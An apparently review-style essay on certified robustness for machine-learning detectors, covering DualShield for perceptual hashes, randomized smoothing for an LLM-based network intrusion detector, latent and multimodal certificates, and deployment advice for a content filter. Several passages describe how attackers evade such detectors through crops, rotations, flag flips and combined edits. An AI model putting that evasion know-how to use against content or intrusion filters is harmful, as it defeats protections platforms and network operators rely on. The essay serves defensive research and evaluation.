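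*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a protection for existing hashes. DualShield repeatedly adds noise to both pictures being compared and takes a vote on whether they match. It also slightly alters a picture before the platform publishes it, so that later copies are easier to recognise. In tests of eight hashes on 512 by 512 colour pictures, attacks by someone who knew the whole system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average without protection and 11.8% with DualShield.

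| l2 norm | Average change | Attacks that succeed against DualShield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (average certified radius) | 0.09 steps | none possible, with 99.9% confidence per pair |
| 40 | 12 steps | 0.09% |
| 90 | 26 steps | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 steps | 30.8% |

The smallest attack limit is more than 130 times the certified radius. Sun and colleagues say that the hashes often withstand far more than the certificate guarantees, and that current attacks may fail well before they reach the system's real weak point. They exclude crops, rotations and colour changes from the certificate and test them separately.

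The certified radius itself provides little information about the hashes. For seven of the eight, the average is 0.2993, exactly the value a unanimous vote gives with 5,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.10. C-PDQ has the same radius, even though it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test. A system that always answers "match" is impossible to evade but useless for finding copies. It is a real counterpart to the constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues imagined.

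Increasing robustness in the norm can also reduce robustness to the edits that pirates use. Sun and colleagues measured how often mild edits, such as a rotation or a light crop, let a copy escape detection. For one hash, SSCD, the rate rose from 0.5% to 23.6% after they added DualShield, mainly because of crops and rotations. The increase was much smaller for most of the other hashes. An operator who looked only at the certificate and the norm-limited attacks would see a clear improvement in SSCD and miss that mild edits now evade it more often.

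In this setting, the defender is the one with a reason to keep changes invisible, because the platform's users expect published pictures to look right. DualShield changes each pixel value by at most 16/255. Sun and colleagues call these changes imperceptible but also report more visible changes in texture for two of the hashes.

### Intrusion detection: the traffic has to work

A network intrusion detector sorts traffic into normal activity and types of attack. Nobody looks at this traffic the way they look at a photograph, so visibility doesn't affect the attacker's choices. The traffic must still carry out the attack, just as modified malware must still work. Gilmer and colleagues consider it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes in the features a detector measures.

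*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses a language model that reads a written description of each connection. It divides the features in that description into three groups by how much control a remote attacker has over them. An attacker can set some directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Others, such as overall flow rates, change only through sustained behaviour, and the rest depend on the remote computer or the network. The method adds noise only to the directly controllable features, and the certificate covers only changes to them.

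The certificate is in l2, but the attacker in Li's threat model can change every controllable feature by up to ε, which is an l-infinity limit. Li treats this mismatch as the most important restriction on the result and calculates the l2 radius needed to cover such an attacker, ε times the square root of the number of controllable features. For ε = 0.05, with noise of σ = 0.25, two language models gave these results:

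| Data set | Controllable features | l2 radius needed | Correct and certified, LLaMA3 / Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69% / 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65% / 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 66% / 65% |

The result in the last row required extra training on noisy data. With the standard training, only 3% to 4% of the RT-IoT2022 samples were correct and certified at the required radius.

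Li's threat model also includes attackers with ε = 0.15 and 0.30. With 200 noisy copies per sample, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.46 at this noise level. Covering an attacker with ε = 0.15 would require a radius of at least 0.56, so none of the certificates behind the table can cover the two stronger attackers. More noise would raise the limit, but Li reports coverage only for the weakest of the three attackers.

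A more basic problem is that the norm does not measure what the attacker has to give up. Li's list of directly controllable features includes TCP flags, which are on-off markers in a packet's header. Switching one on changes its value from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1, far outside both the certificate and the ε limit. Li notes that an attacker within the certified radii cannot flip a flag and therefore considers the certificate conservative for these features. But a real attacker can flip one if the traffic still works afterwards, which depends on network protocols rather than on the norm of the change.

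Choosing the features an attacker controls made the guarantee more relevant but didn't make certificates more common. Li also took models trained with noise on all features and certified them with test noise on either the controllable features or an equal number of random ones. On average, 70% of samples were correct and certified with the controllable features and 72% with the random ones. A certificate for random features would mostly cover changes that a remote attacker can't make directly.

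Li's experiments are all on stored benchmark data, and running an eight-billion-parameter model 200 times per connection is too slow for live traffic.

### The case for norm certificates

None of these settings has an attacker whose real limit is a norm. There are still good reasons to compute norm certificates.

A certificate sets a floor that better attacks cannot lower. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later tests showed to be weaker than first reported. They also describe papers that reported more robustness against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result makes no sense and usually means that an attack got stuck. A sound certificate avoids this kind of error, but its value depends on how high the floor is. For the perceptual hashes, a floor of 0.3 rules out only changes far smaller than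 those any attacker in the experiment used.

Researchers also need norms as a common measure to tell whether a 2026 method improves on one from 2019. Cullen and colleagues find this measure incomplete because papers rarely compare the computing time and memory required by different families of certificates, and the main annual competition for verification tools compares only interval-type methods. A certified radius is also hard to interpret without knowledge of the data, since a radius of 2 around an input may contain no other clean input or the whole data set.

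Cullen and colleagues accept that any guarantee, even an incomplete one, improves security in principle, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other protections. They support this prediction with a parallel from data privacy, where they see a risk that formal guarantees turn into advertising, but they offer no study of people who use certified systems. The technical limits of certificates are much better established than their effect on users.

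### Certificates for rotations, patches and other changes

The proof behind randomized smoothing works for any list of numbers to which one can add Gaussian noise, not only pixel values. If the numbers control a larger change, such as the angle of a rotation, a small radius can cover pictures that are far apart in pixel norms.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an image generator, which turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. They generate pictures from noisy copies of the code and take a vote among a classifier's answers. The usual formula then gives a certified radius around the code, and pictures within that radius can differ by amounts that would be huge in pixel norms. A second certificate covers changes to named attributes. Their bird generator has 15 on/off attributes. They flip each one at random with a set probability,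 and the vote certifies that the answer stays the same under up to a certain number of flips.

These certificates cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't apply when an attacker adds a sticker or a few odd pixels. The proof also doesn't establish whether the correct label stays the same when attributes are flipped. Some attributes may distinguish one species from another, so a classifier whose prediction stays the same after several flips may be making invariance errors. Zhang and colleagues avoid the question of correctness by testing only pictures on which two classifiers agree and using the classifiers' shared answer as the reference.

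Other certificates also have definite limits. The patch defences described earlier cover any change inside a small square but none outside it. A certificate for rotations covers a range of angles, and its proof must also account for the small errors introduced by recalculating pixel values for the rotated image. For text, a certificate can limit the number of insertions, deletions and replacements.

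Separate certificates for different kinds of change do not guarantee robustness to those changes combined. Delattre and colleagues prove this for pictures and text. The certificate for each assumes that the other stays the same, so an attacker who changes both can alter the model's answer while staying within both limits. Their joint proof covers one combination of picture and text changes, and takes about 500 seconds per example on a fast processor, compared with 156 for the picture alone. An alternative that samples parts of the picture and text certified none of their examples. The pirates on YouTube combined zooming, blurring and changes of colour, and a joint proof would have to cover each kind of change they used.

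### Advice on deployment

The main official guidance is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the OECD, the taxonomy pairs each category of attack with possible defences and assesses their limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the agency sees significant challenges in defending machine-learning systems and has asked researchers for better methods. The warning applies to defences in general, so it is no particular reason to prefer or reject certificates.

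Cullen and colleagues offer more specific advice:

- Show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.
- Choose a certificate that fits the expected attacker, both in its norm and in the kind of change it covers.
- Explain what a radius means for the data in question.
- Make the certificate one part of a larger process that also includes rules, other automatic checks and human reviewers.

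Cullen and colleagues note that NIST's risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 both treat security as continuous monitoring. They suggest that a small organisation might satisfy an auditor just by recording certificates, while a larger one would have to decide how a certified radius affects later steps.

They also argue that the only reliable and actionable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. A missing certificate does mean that no guarantee applies, but treating it as an alarm would produce frequent false alarms. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, only 37% of clean pictures had a correct answer with a certificate of radius 1. Sending every uncertified picture to a person is practical only if the filter certifies most ordinary pictures.

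### A filter certified at radius 1

Suppose a photo-sharing service shrinks every upload to 224 by 224 pixels and uses a smoothed filter to label it "banned" or "allowed". The operator tests the filter on 1,000 banned pictures. The filter labels 900 of them "banned", and 600 of those labels have a certified l2 radius of at least 1.

The operator can conclude that an attacker who changes the shrunken pictures by less than 1 can get at most 400 of the 1,000 accepted. Of these, 100 pass without any attack, and the other 300 are uncertain. This limit holds for every attack method, known or not, apart from the small statistical error in each certificate. It holds only if the service holds back pictures on which the filter abstains, because an attacker can sometimes force an abstention within the certified radius.

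The operator cannot conclude that the filter catches 600 pictures after visible editing. The 10-pixel border in the earlier example had a norm of 80. The filter might handle such a border well or fail every time, and only a separate test can show which. The certificate also does not cover every change a person would overlook, since a norm of 1 is an average change of only 0.7 steps per value.

An unknown user submits a picture, and the filter labels it "allowed" with a certified radius of 1. If the user started from a picture that the filter would have banned, the change must have had a norm of at least 1. The operator still can't infer that the picture is harmless, because the filter misses one in ten pictures that should be banned even without an attack, and a larger change may have produced a spoofed certificate. If the filter labels a picture "banned", any attempt to get it allowed has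 failed, whatever the certified radius.

Certifying live uploads would also take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 110 seconds per picture, and at that rate 100,000 uploads a day would occupy about 127 graphics processors around the clock. The operator would need far less computation to certify only the test pictures, whose correct labels it knows, whenever the filter changes.

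The operator can collect the altered copies that users have tried to upload and measure the distance between each copy and its original. If most of the distances are near 80, increasing the certified radius from 1 to 2 would cover none of those copies, and the money would be better spent testing the filter on borders, crops and blurring.
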